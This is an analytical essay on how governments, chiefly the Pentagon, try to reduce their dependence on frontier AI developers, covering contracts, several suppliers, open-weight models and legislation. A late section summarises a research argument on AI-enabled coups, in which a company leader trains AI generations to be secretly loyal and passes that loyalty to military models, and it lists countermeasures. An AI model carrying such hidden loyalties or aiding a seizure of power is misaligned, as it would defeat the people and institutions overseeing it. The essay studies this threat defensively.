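The EU launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative in early June to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. Even if it builds all five planned sites, they will have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the 550,000 SpaceX's Colossus 2 had by August. Europe will also have to import the chips. The Commission is also negotiating. It wants a regular dialogue with Washington that would cover frontier models, but its spokesperson said EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". So far, the EU has gained more from OpenAI's offer than from either approach.

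Britain has spent less, and has concentrated on the capacity to run and test models. Its main public supercomputer for AI, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. AISI has been the better investment for gaining access to models, but no law requires American companies to cooperate with it. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, although American bodies had tested it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so this may have been one company's decision about one model.

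The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in bargaining with Washington. In return for American chips, it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Abu Dhabi's government also has a $3.54 billion cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, but the American company Oracle operates it. The country still got no exemption from the controls in June. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios afterwards that trusted partners should help set such controls rather than have them imposed. The country also uses Alibaba's Qwen as a base for a national model, which gives it an alternative to American models.

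Some countries have national models trained from scratch. In South Korea, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1 in about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips and published the weights. That is at most 2.7 million chip-hours, or about $8 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of training a frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS says all the national models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier, though some are useful.

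None of these governments has a public guarantee that Washington will not cut it off again. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that they seek one, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. The G7 countries have discussed a similar "trusted partners" scheme.

Governments may not trust such a guarantee, however. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States controlled GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being a US ally for decades. Galileo's satellites work for years, but a frontier model falls behind within months, so a country that wanted its own frontier AI would have to keep paying for new models.

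## How governments are reducing their dependence

Even the US government, which has jurisdiction over the leading developers, spent 2026 trying to depend on them less. It rewrote contracts, signed up more suppliers and asked Congress for money to build its own AI data centres. Such measures affect different parts of the earlier loss formula. A contract that keeps a supplier from leaving early protects B, the value a government still gets while it switches. A second supplier, or software that works with any company's model, shortens T, the switching time. An open-weight model sets a minimum for S, the value of the substitute.

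### Contract terms

In a January memo, Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days, until about 8 July, to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. He also directed officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) interprets this requirement as covering the safety software around a model as well as the contract. DW reported that by May the Pentagon was describing its new agreements for classified networks as covering "lawful operational use".

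Such terms cost the government almost nothing and take away a supplier's right to object to a lawful use. Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, explains that the government also has the advantage in any dispute over what the terms mean, because the Pentagon decides what is lawful at the moment of use. Under ordinary federal contract rules, a company that disagrees generally has to keep working and claim money later. Many of the AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated.

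But a contract term cannot ensure that software works as the contract requires. OpenAI runs its own filters on the models it supplies, and Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful request. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff he hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". By that reasoning, the government would tolerate the filters only while OpenAI's models are better than the alternatives.

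The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the government, proposed stronger terms in March 2026. Its draft clause in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

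The "irrevocable" licence lasted only as long as the contract. The ban on refusals also left a large gap, because it did not require suppliers to retrain a model or change its weights. The clause would have overridden usage policies and probably some filters, but not trained refusals like those that staff at the Centers for Disease Control encountered in 2025.

The Pentagon has tried to deal with trained refusals by asking OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A buyer can test a model's refusal rate before accepting it, so this requirement is easier to enforce than a general promise about lawful use.

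After heavy criticism from industry, GSA dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals in June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The law firm Venable (2026) noted that the June licence was still irrevocable but covered only the work defined in the contract. The final clause took effect on 19 October and apparently did not restore the broader licence.

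The final clause overrides a supplier's conflicting commercial terms, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains. A usage policy on a company's website may therefore have no force. A company that wants to rule out a use has to get the limit into the contract's description of the work.

Less contested parts of the clause may protect agencies better, because they make it easier to leave a supplier. The March draft required suppliers to let agencies export their data, including past conversations and custom knowledge bases, in a form complete enough to rebuild in another system. The final version also covers data portability and exit planning, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that an agency can suspend use of a model at any time, and that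 a supplier has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or performance.

On 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers three templates for AI purchases: a form for choosing what a supplier must disclose, instructions for bidders and sample contract language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes them as a way to enforce the Trump administration's rules on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and does not mention any term on lawful use. But according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, officials may use them to ask for a supplier's acceptable use policy and for details of its training, content moderation and safeguards. The Pentagon could then learn about a limit built into a model before relying on it.

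The templates would do little for a soldier whose AI model refused a request in combat, because a supplier has 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect output. They also may not apply to classified networks. The Vanguard USA notes that the White House memo behind them exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the rules there where practicable. The guidance could also leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers. Lyskawa (2026) warns in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that the guidance's broad language may deter smaller companies from bidding.

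No contract guarantees that the next model will be good. Under GSA's March draft, suppliers would only have to make a "reasonable effort" to offer a successor alongside the old model, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This would give an agency time to test the successor, but would not oblige anyone to build one.

A stricter contract could require the government's version of a model to match the developer's public version on agreed tests. Those tests would detect a deliberately inferior military model, but not a decline caused by the developer's best researchers leaving, because both versions would get worse. The developer could still decline to sign another contract when this one ended.

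### Several suppliers

In July 2025, well before its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Yet early in 2026, only Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified networks. A contract with a second supplier makes switching faster only once the new model has passed its security review and people can use it.

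Emil Michael has since called relying on one model a mistake, even apart from the dispute. He told reporters that the single supplier might have fallen behind its rivals. Having several suppliers protects against a supplier falling behind as well as against refusals.

Of the eight companies that signed agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks in May 2026, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX make frontier models, so the Pentagon has three suppliers for its most demanding work. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide the computers and platforms that run the models, while Nvidia and Reflection signed to supply open-weight models.

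Some of the eight tech firms that the Pentagon cleared to deploy their AI already had contracts, and others were still settling the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it was paying. Each new supplier also requires its own security approval, testing and training.

The terms varied. A person familiar with one company's agreement said it called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for uses consistent with constitutional rights (Newsmax, *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems*, 2026). These terms are close to what Anthropic had asked for. The Pentagon seems more flexible about wording than Hegseth's memo suggests, as long as it keeps the final say over what the wording means.

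Having several suppliers doesn't protect a government if they all refuse the same use. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that each of the three frontier developers has a 30 percent chance of refusing a particular use. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 2.7 percent. But they hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same evidence about model failures, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent. If there is also a 10 percent chance of an event that makes all of them refuse, such as a lethal accident, the total rises to about 12 percent. Adding a fourth developer would reduce it only to about 11 percent.

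A government can get around a joint refusal if even one company is willing to supply it. Tillipman quotes Altman as predicting that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". The Pentagon would then depend on that company alone for everything the others had ruled out. xAI is owned by SpaceX, whose service to Ukraine's drones slowed in October 2026 without anyone accepting responsibility.

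Civilian agencies are meanwhile using Anthropic's products more. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that weekly users of the company's government product have increased about eightfold since February, by Anthropic's own count, and that in October the company signed a new agreement offering public bodies a 40 percent discount. The agreement replaced an introductory price of $1, so agencies that built Claude into their work at almost no cost now have to pay for what they use.

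Anthropic estimates that the discount could save the government $1 billion. If that figure covers the discount alone, the company expects purchases worth $2.5 billion at full price, or $1.5 billion after the discount. The agreement has no minimum spend, so agencies can leave without a penalty, but leaving will become harder the more they use Claude.

### Replaceable design

A second supplier is of limited use if a government has built every program and procedure around the first supplier's model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design in which models are replaceable parts. It defines "decision sovereignty" as state control over which outputs may inform which actions, where each task goes, which model version runs, what the system may refuse, what records it keeps and who approves the final action.

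Their design has six layers. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of last night's intercepted messages, with possible targets marked.

1. **Input and provenance.** Software records where each message came from, how reliable the source is and what remains uncertain.
2. **Analytical models.** One or more models write the summary and mark the targets. Commercial suppliers' models belong only in this layer.
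3. **Orchestration.** Software that the state controls chooses the model, turns its answer into a standard format and sends the request elsewhere if that model is unavailable.
4. **Constraints and review.** The state's own rules decide which answers a person has to check, such as any that mark an individual as a target.
5. **Authorisation.** Nothing happens until a designated officer approves it. A model's output cannot set off a strike by itself.
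6. **Audit and rollback.** The system logs the model, version, request, rules applied and human decisions, and lets operators go back to an earlier version.

The standard format does the most to shorten the switching time. If the targeting software receives answers only in that format, engineers can change the model without rewriting the software. The military also keeps its rules about human review, because they are in the fourth layer and not in a supplier's product.

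The orchestration layer can't override a refusal that a developer has trained into a model. It can only send the request to another model, which works if that model doesn't also refuse and is good enough at the task. The design is therefore useful only if the government has several suppliers and they don't all adopt the same limit.

An orchestration layer may also shift a government's dependence to the company that supplies it. Wei and Shu want the state to own this layer, but at the Pentagon, Palantir's Maven handles much of the orchestration. To own the layer in practice, a government would need its own engineers to write and maintain the software.

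Testing is the main running cost of keeping spare models. If a military uses models for 50 kinds of task and each model has six new versions a year, it has to run 300 tests a year for one model and 900 for three. It could test less, but then the spare models might not work when it needed them.

Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual, not experimental. They keep the inner workings of their own system, the Energetic Paradigm, as trade secrets, so outsiders can judge only the general plan.

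The replacement of Claude in Maven is the closest thing to a real trial. It changed the model and kept the platform, much as Wei and Shu recommend. But EuroZprávy.cz reports in *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil* that Claude and Maven were too closely tied for an overnight change. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that the Pentagon says it is still building an architecture to avoid being locked into one AI supplier.

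Wei and Shu suggest asking, for any system, whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. A military could test this by switching off its main model for a day during an exercise. It would lose some of that day's work, but it would learn how long it takes to switch to another model before a supplier forced it to switch.

### Open-weight models

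Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open-weight models, despite their apparent openness, are the best instrument of state control because no supplier can take them back.

He is right about withdrawal, but his claim that open models have reached the frontier is too strong. At the end of 2026 the best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones. The gap varies with the task. It was wide for the hardest exploits in the British and American tests in July, but a ministry using a model to summarise letters would hardly notice it.

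The earlier formula gives an idea of what such a model is worth as insurance. In the invented case with no substitute at all, the government lost 144 units over two years. Suppose it had already installed an open-weight model worth 7 a month, compared with 10 for the product it lost, and could switch in half a month at a cost of 1:

Loss = 0.5 × 6 + 1 + 23.5 × 3 = 74.5

The open-weight model roughly halves the loss if every company refuses, but the government has to provide chips, security reviews and staff who can run it.

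Relying on open-weight models is particularly difficult for the US government because the best ones are Chinese. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that GSA's final clause tells contractors to use American systems as much as they can. The clause relaxes the rules on foreign control for "fully open" models, whose makers also publish their code and training data, but not for models that come with weights alone. The lag that matters for American agencies is therefore that of the best American open-weight model, which is longer. Michael has described open models from companies such as Nvidia and Reflection as a priority for this reason.

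This protection also depends on companies continuing to publish models. If they stopped, governments would keep the models they had, but those would fall further behind with each new closed release.

### Government data centres

A government that holds a model's weights also needs computers to run them. For the 2027 financial year, the Trump administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. At the same cost per unit of computing power as Amazon's New Carlisle site, that would buy the equivalent of about 920,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

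With that much hardware, the government could run several frontier models at once, and no cloud company could close its account. It would still depend on chip makers for repairs and new chips. It would also need a capable model, and if developers refused to supply one, it would have to use open-weight models or train its own.

Congress has not yet agreed to provide the $46 billion. The administration put it in a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called this strategy "risky and uncoordinated". Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary defence budget, mainly to protect items such as munitions, missile defence and autonomous systems. It is unclear whether that included any of the AI money.

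Little time remains to pass the rest of the package. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January, and passing it through reconciliation would need party-line Republican votes before then, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### Reserve commissions and direct hiring

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, OpenAI's chief product officer, and a former head of research at OpenAI. Each was to serve about 120 hours a year. Their combined hours would equal about a quarter of one full-time job, so the Army was getting only advice from them.

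Some of the military's tech reservists also worked for companies that sell to the Pentagon, so they could not make it independent of its suppliers. A much larger reserve of AI engineers might help more, because the government can call reservists up in a crisis. But joining is voluntary, and the engineers who would refuse military work are the least likely to join.

In December 2025, the US government's personnel office introduced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly for two years at a time. Their advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000 would total $150 million to $200 million a year. They could install models, connect them to databases and maintain an orchestration layer, but they could not train a frontier model. Because the terms are short, many would leave soon after learning how the government's systems work.

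The US government has also lost in-house engineers. In March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, its software team, and that spring nearly everyone resigned from the Defense Digital Service, a similar group at the Pentagon. High pay at AI companies makes it expensive for governments to keep their own engineers.

### Shareholdings and nationalisation

A government can also buy part of a supplier. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid from grants it had already promised. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most questions. The investment may help keep an American manufacturer in business, but it does not give the government a right to Intel's future chips.

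A stake in a leading AI developer would cost far more. At Anthropic's reported valuation of over $900 billion, 10 percent would cost at least $90 billion. A majority would cost more than $450 billion, about 40 percent of the $1.1 trillion the administration requested for ordinary defence spending in 2027. Even a majority stake might not give the government control, because a separate trust has the right to choose most of Anthropic's directors.

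A cheaper option is a "golden share", a special share that lets a government veto certain company decisions. The American government received one when Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, and can use it to block decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing some plants. A similar share in an AI company could let a government stop the company from moving abroad or selling itself to a foreign buyer, but would not let it force researchers to build a better model.

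Nationalisation would give the government the weights, the chips and the legal right to set every policy. A president would almost certainly need a new law and would have to pay compensation. A legislature can act quickly. In April 2025 the British Parliament took one day to pass a law letting ministers take control of British Steel's works at Scunthorpe, whose Chinese owner was preparing to shut down the blast furnaces.

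A government that nationalised an AI developer against its staff's wishes could end up owning one excellent model and losing many of the people able to improve it. Unlike steelworkers who want their furnaces to stay lit, AI researchers might not want to work for the state, and could threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

### The defence bill for 2027

Congress sets much of the Pentagon's policy in an annual defence authorisation bill. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compared the House and Senate versions in July. Both would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights generally let the government share a supplier's technical data with another company working for it, but not for commercial use.

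That could shorten the time it takes to switch if it covered the software connecting a model to military systems. But the Senate's version is narrower and does not settle how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. AI developers are often one or both. The House also wants to limit the standard clauses that apply to commercial products, which might leave more of a developer's ordinary terms in force.

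Field reports that a Senate provision would protect equity stakes in missile manufacturers. The provision does not cover shares in AI developers. Congressional leaders have agreed to add chip-tracking and export measures to the final bill, and these may affect AI companies more directly than the rest of it.

A law could also restrict autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the two uses that Anthropic refused. The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in its own directive, which it can rewrite, although Congress requires it to report changes. Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should decide such questions, because a contract binds only the parties that signed it.

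Clear statutory limits on how the government uses AI would indirectly reduce its dependence on AI companies. A developer that trusted the law would have less reason to insist on its own limits, so the Pentagon could choose among more suppliers. But the Pentagon would have to give up some uses whichever company it bought from. This approach would fail if developers doubted that officials would obey the law, or expected Congress to repeal it.

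Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December, so neither of its limits had legal force. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicted that the bill would be settled together with defence spending. Government funding runs out on 11 December, and Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reported that few working days were left for either the bill or defence spending. If the bill slips into January, Democrats will decide what is in it, and they have promised to scrutinise the administration's contracts and investments closely.

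### Measures against each kind of dependence

| Measure | Chips | Models | Staff | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Little effect | Remove a supplier's right to object and make leaving easier, but cannot secure good successors | No effect | "Lawful use" terms common at the Pentagon; GSA clause in force |
| Several suppliers | Add cloud companies that use different chips | Shorten switching unless all refuse | Reduce the harm from resignations at one company | Eight companies signed, three of which make frontier models |
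| Replaceable design | Little effect | Shortens switching | Needs government engineers | Partly achieved in Maven; Wei and Shu's full design untested |
| Open-weight models | Need chips the government controls | Provide an older substitute that nobody can withdraw | Need people to run and adapt them | Best ones are Chinese; Pentagon has signed Nvidia and Reflection |
| Government data centres | Protect existing capacity, not future deliveries | No help without a model to run | Need operators | $46 billion requested; Congress has not agreed |
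| Hiring and reserve commissions | No effect | Help to install and repair models, not to train frontier ones | Replace some suppliers' engineers | Four Army officers commissioned; about 1,000 civilian posts planned |
| Shares and nationalisation | Stake in Intel brings no right to its chips | A majority might bring control of a developer | Researchers can still leave | About 10 percent of Intel |
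| 2027 defence bill | Would add chip tracking and export limits | Could widen rights to technical data | No direct effect | Not yet law |

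## Whether companies should hold this power

Governments that rewrite contracts or sign up more suppliers are trying to make it harder for companies to refuse them. Critics of Anthropic think governments are right to do this, because only elected governments should decide how a country fights and spies. Anthropic's defenders think a supplier is sometimes right to refuse. Others want legislatures to set the limits, rather than chief executives or defence secretaries.

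### The case against

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, argued in February 2026 that it was undemocratic for the company to limit military use of its AI. He told reporters that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the detailed rules. In his view, a company that adds further policies takes over their job (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

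The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O’Neill (2026), the institute's chief legal officer, similarly argues that a company marketing itself as indispensable to the country's future cannot then decide when the country may use its technology in its own defence.

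Voters can remove a president and judges can overrule one, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. The charge that Anthropic embedded itself in the military and then used that position to impose limits is weaker, because its two limits were in its terms from the start and the Pentagon accepted them before it came to rely on Claude. The charge would be much stronger against a company that announced a new limit only after the military depended on it.

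A second objection is the risk to soldiers. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said Anthropic's limits could jeopardise critical operations and put "our warfighters at risk", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle raised the possibility that the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn’t aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer disputed this.

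Swingle's worry is reasonable for refusals that a developer trains into a model, because they may go undiscovered until the model refuses a soldier's request. It applies less to limits written in a contract, because a commander who knows about a limit can plan around it, as with the range of a missile. Military opinion was also divided. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

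Critics also fear that a company will use its power for money or politics. Thayer (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, describes Anthropic as a rich company with "a clear ideological agenda" and asks what would stop it from putting the same pressure on contractors such as Palantir. Thayer says Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 25 percent, and doubts that Amodei can claim the moral high ground while building it.

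Some people who distrust the Pentagon are also sceptical of Anthropic's motives. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders call its stand "primarily posturing" in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). They point out that a reputation for trustworthiness helps sell AI models. However, Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is some evidence against a pure profit motive, but it also shows a company making a decision about foreign policy.

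Elon Musk's conduct in Ukraine supports the critics' case better than Anthropic's does. In 2022 he reportedly had Starlink coverage cut during a Ukrainian offensive because he feared escalation. Anyone who defends a company's freedom to refuse has to explain why that freedom should cover Anthropic's refusal and not Musk's. One difference is that Anthropic stated its limits before the sale and kept serving the customer while the customer found a replacement, whereas Ukrainian troops lost their connection mid-battle without warning.

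### The case for

The simplest defence of this power is that a company may choose what it sells. Schneier and Sanders think the Pentagon was equally entitled to want a product without ethical limits, since it routinely buys weapons. In their view, the dispute was an ordinary disagreement between buyer and seller until the Pentagon threatened to punish the seller.

They also doubt that Anthropic had much of a veto. They write that people shown answers from two leading models prefer the better model's answer only about six times in ten, and that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models. Such preferences are weak evidence of how well a model handles secret intelligence. But Thayer also expected the Pentagon to use another company's system, which is hard to reconcile with his warnings about a private veto.

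Both claims can be true at different times. The Pentagon could not easily replace Claude in February 2026, but by October it had done so. A refusal is closest to a veto during the time it takes the government to switch suppliers. That is a reason to make suppliers give notice and keep the service running in the meantime, rather than to forbid them to refuse. Amodei offered much the same arrangement when he proposed an orderly handover at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers.

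A developer also knows its product's faults. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepts that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but says today's models are too unreliable to run them. He says the Pentagon did not accept his offer to work with it on making them more reliable. A developer that knows of such faults clearly has a duty to warn its customer. It is less clear that the faults justify a refusal, because armies knowingly use dangerous equipment when the alternative is worse. The best reason to go further than a warning is that civilians, who never agreed to the risk, would also die if the weapon failed. The argument no longer applies once the models become reliable enough.

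The last defence of this power is that the law has not kept up with technology. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, but until recently they could not employ enough people to read them all. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, imagines a linguist at the National Security Agency who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. The agency would save that person for its most important targets. A model that does the same work for almost nothing removes the need to choose between targets, so a law written when analysts were scarce now permits far more surveillance than lawmakers had reason to expect.

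Critics can reply that Congress knows about this gap. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended. One could read this as a decision to allow the purchases, which a company has no right to reverse, or as a failure to decide. I put little weight on either reading, because bills fail in the Senate for many reasons.

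The Washington Examiner opinion piece *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* repeats the Pentagon's reply that existing law already gave Anthropic the protection it wanted. That reply holds only if both sides mean the same thing by "mass surveillance". Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* objects that what counts as "lawful" can depend on classified interpretations that neither the public nor the supplier can read.

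### Refusing together

Just Security called on OpenAI, Google and xAI to join Anthropic in rejecting the Pentagon's terms. It argued that because few companies make frontier models, they have leverage if they act together, but very little if one of them accepts the terms.

In an earlier invented example, a company valued its limit at 15 and expected to lose 13 by refusing. Suppose that 6 of the 15 comes from keeping its own product out of a programme and 9 from stopping the programme altogether. If the company refuses alone and a rival takes the work, it gains only 6 and still loses 13, so it does better to give in. If every capable rival refuses too, it gains the full 15 and does better to refuse.

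Companies that share a limit on government work are in much the same position as the officers in Naunihal Singh's theory of coups, who each want to do what the others are doing. But one developer that doesn't care about the limit can take the work, and then no company gets the benefit of keeping the limit together. xAI had reportedly agreed to unrestricted classified use before the day of Anthropic's deadline, and OpenAI signed that day.

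Antitrust law is the other obstacle. Under American law, a company can generally decide on its own whom to serve, but competitors who agree to refuse a customer may be taking part in an illegal boycott. In 1983 about 100 lawyers whom the city of Washington paid to defend poor people stopped taking new cases until it raised their fees. The city gave in within two weeks. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal, even though the lawyers said they were also making a political point.

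AI companies that jointly refused to supply the government could argue that they weren't asking for more money. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, whose participants sought no special advantage for themselves. But those participants were mostly customers, not competing suppliers, and in 1978 the court rejected engineers' claim that safety justified a ban on competitive bidding. A joint refusal would be legally risky, and the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute such boycotts under antitrust law, is part of the government the companies would be refusing to supply. Companies can more safely lobby Congress together, or announce the same limit after each decides on it independently.

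The democratic objection would be strongest against a joint refusal, even a legal one. A government can buy elsewhere when one company refuses, but if all of them refuse, a few executives have a veto over an elected government.

### "AI-Enabled Coups"

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about a future in which governments no longer need many people at all. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) sets out their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

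1. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and their reluctance to carry out illegal orders limits what he can do. Kapp's putsch failed in 1920 partly for this reason.
2. AI systems that surpass the best human experts, together with robots, could do these people's work. Their makers could also build them to obey one person.
3. A plotter would not have to automate the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.
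4. Whoever controls such systems could therefore seize power with very little human support. That might be a president or a general, but it might also be the head of an AI company.

A company leader could be especially dangerous because he would control the systems' training. He might first replace his researchers with AI that follows his orders, then have it make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass that loyalty on, eventually to the models an army uses. The government's lawyers had a similar fear about a "poisoned" Claude. The leader could also keep the best hacking or planning abilities for himself.

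The same company could also be a check on a president, by training its models to refuse illegal orders and by writing limits into its contracts. Forethought wants such contracts to let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous projects. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking something close to this.

Its other safeguards aim to stop either side from acting alone:

- Militaries would buy AI from several independent developers and divide command of it, so that no one person controls enough force for a coup.
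- Outside auditors would examine models, training data and code for secret loyalties. Developers would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, to reveal later tampering.
- Developers would tell legislators from all the major parties what their best models can do, and share access to dangerous abilities with several trusted bodies.
- Governments would avoid merging frontier AI development into a single project unless they needed to do so to reduce other risks.

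Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that their scenario needs AI far more capable than the models of April 2025. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, so the step in which it replaces researchers looks closer, but armies still consist mainly of people. They also admit that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, and that a model may not recognise a plot, because much of the work involved looks like ordinary lobbying or security research. They offer no calculation to support their judgement that countermeasures could reduce the risk to "very low levels".

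One of their reasons for optimism, that governments cannot change a supplier's terms of service on their own, is now weaker. It is still formally true, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has since shown that a government can punish a supplier that will not change its terms.

Trained refusals have run into legal trouble too. The D.C. Circuit counted it against Anthropic that the company, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A developer that trained a military model to refuse illegal orders would also be encoding restrictions. The Pentagon could say it objects only to restrictions on lawful uses, but its own lawyers would decide which uses are lawful.

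The safeguards can also work against one another. Buying from several developers protects an army from one company's secret loyalties, but it also makes each company's refusal matter less. That is a good trade if coups by company leaders are the greater danger, but if a president is the greater danger, the developers need to share at least a few limits.

### Limits set by legislatures

People on opposite sides of the Anthropic dispute agree that Congress should do more. Schneier on Security calls for new legal restrictions on military uses that the public finds unacceptable and stronger protection for companies in government procurement. Thayer says that a company worried about legal surveillance should raise it with Congress instead of in a contract negotiation. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) complains that companies and officials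 are settling such questions in private contracts, while binding treaties cover nuclear technology and aviation.

A statute applies to every agency and every supplier, so the government can't escape it by switching from Anthropic to xAI. Legislators debate it in public, and a later majority can repeal it. A company's policy has none of these advantages, and the company can drop it for a better contract. Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons in 2025.

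The main difficulty is that the executive interprets the law before anyone else does. From 2006, with a secret court's approval, the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a statute about business records "relevant" to an investigation. The public learned of the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. In 2011 the Obama administration avoided a 60-day limit on unauthorised wars by arguing that its air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities".

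Courts may also be unable to help in time. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the people suing could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications. A law on military AI would therefore need someone who can see how agencies use the models. Inspectors who report to Congress could do this if they had access to the logs.

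### A lawful but disputed surveillance programme

Suppose an intelligence agency buys location and browsing records and wants to use an AI model to profile everyone who attended a protest. Government lawyers have approved the plan, no court has ruled on it, and Congress has debated a ban without passing one.

Michael's argument implies that the supplier should provide the model and leave voters to judge the policy, but voters can't judge a programme they don't know about. A company that refuses openly during contract talks at least alerts them to the issue, though it probably can't stop the programme, because a rival is likely to take the work. Once the model is on a classified network, the developer may never learn about the programme, and if it does, it could break the law by revealing it.

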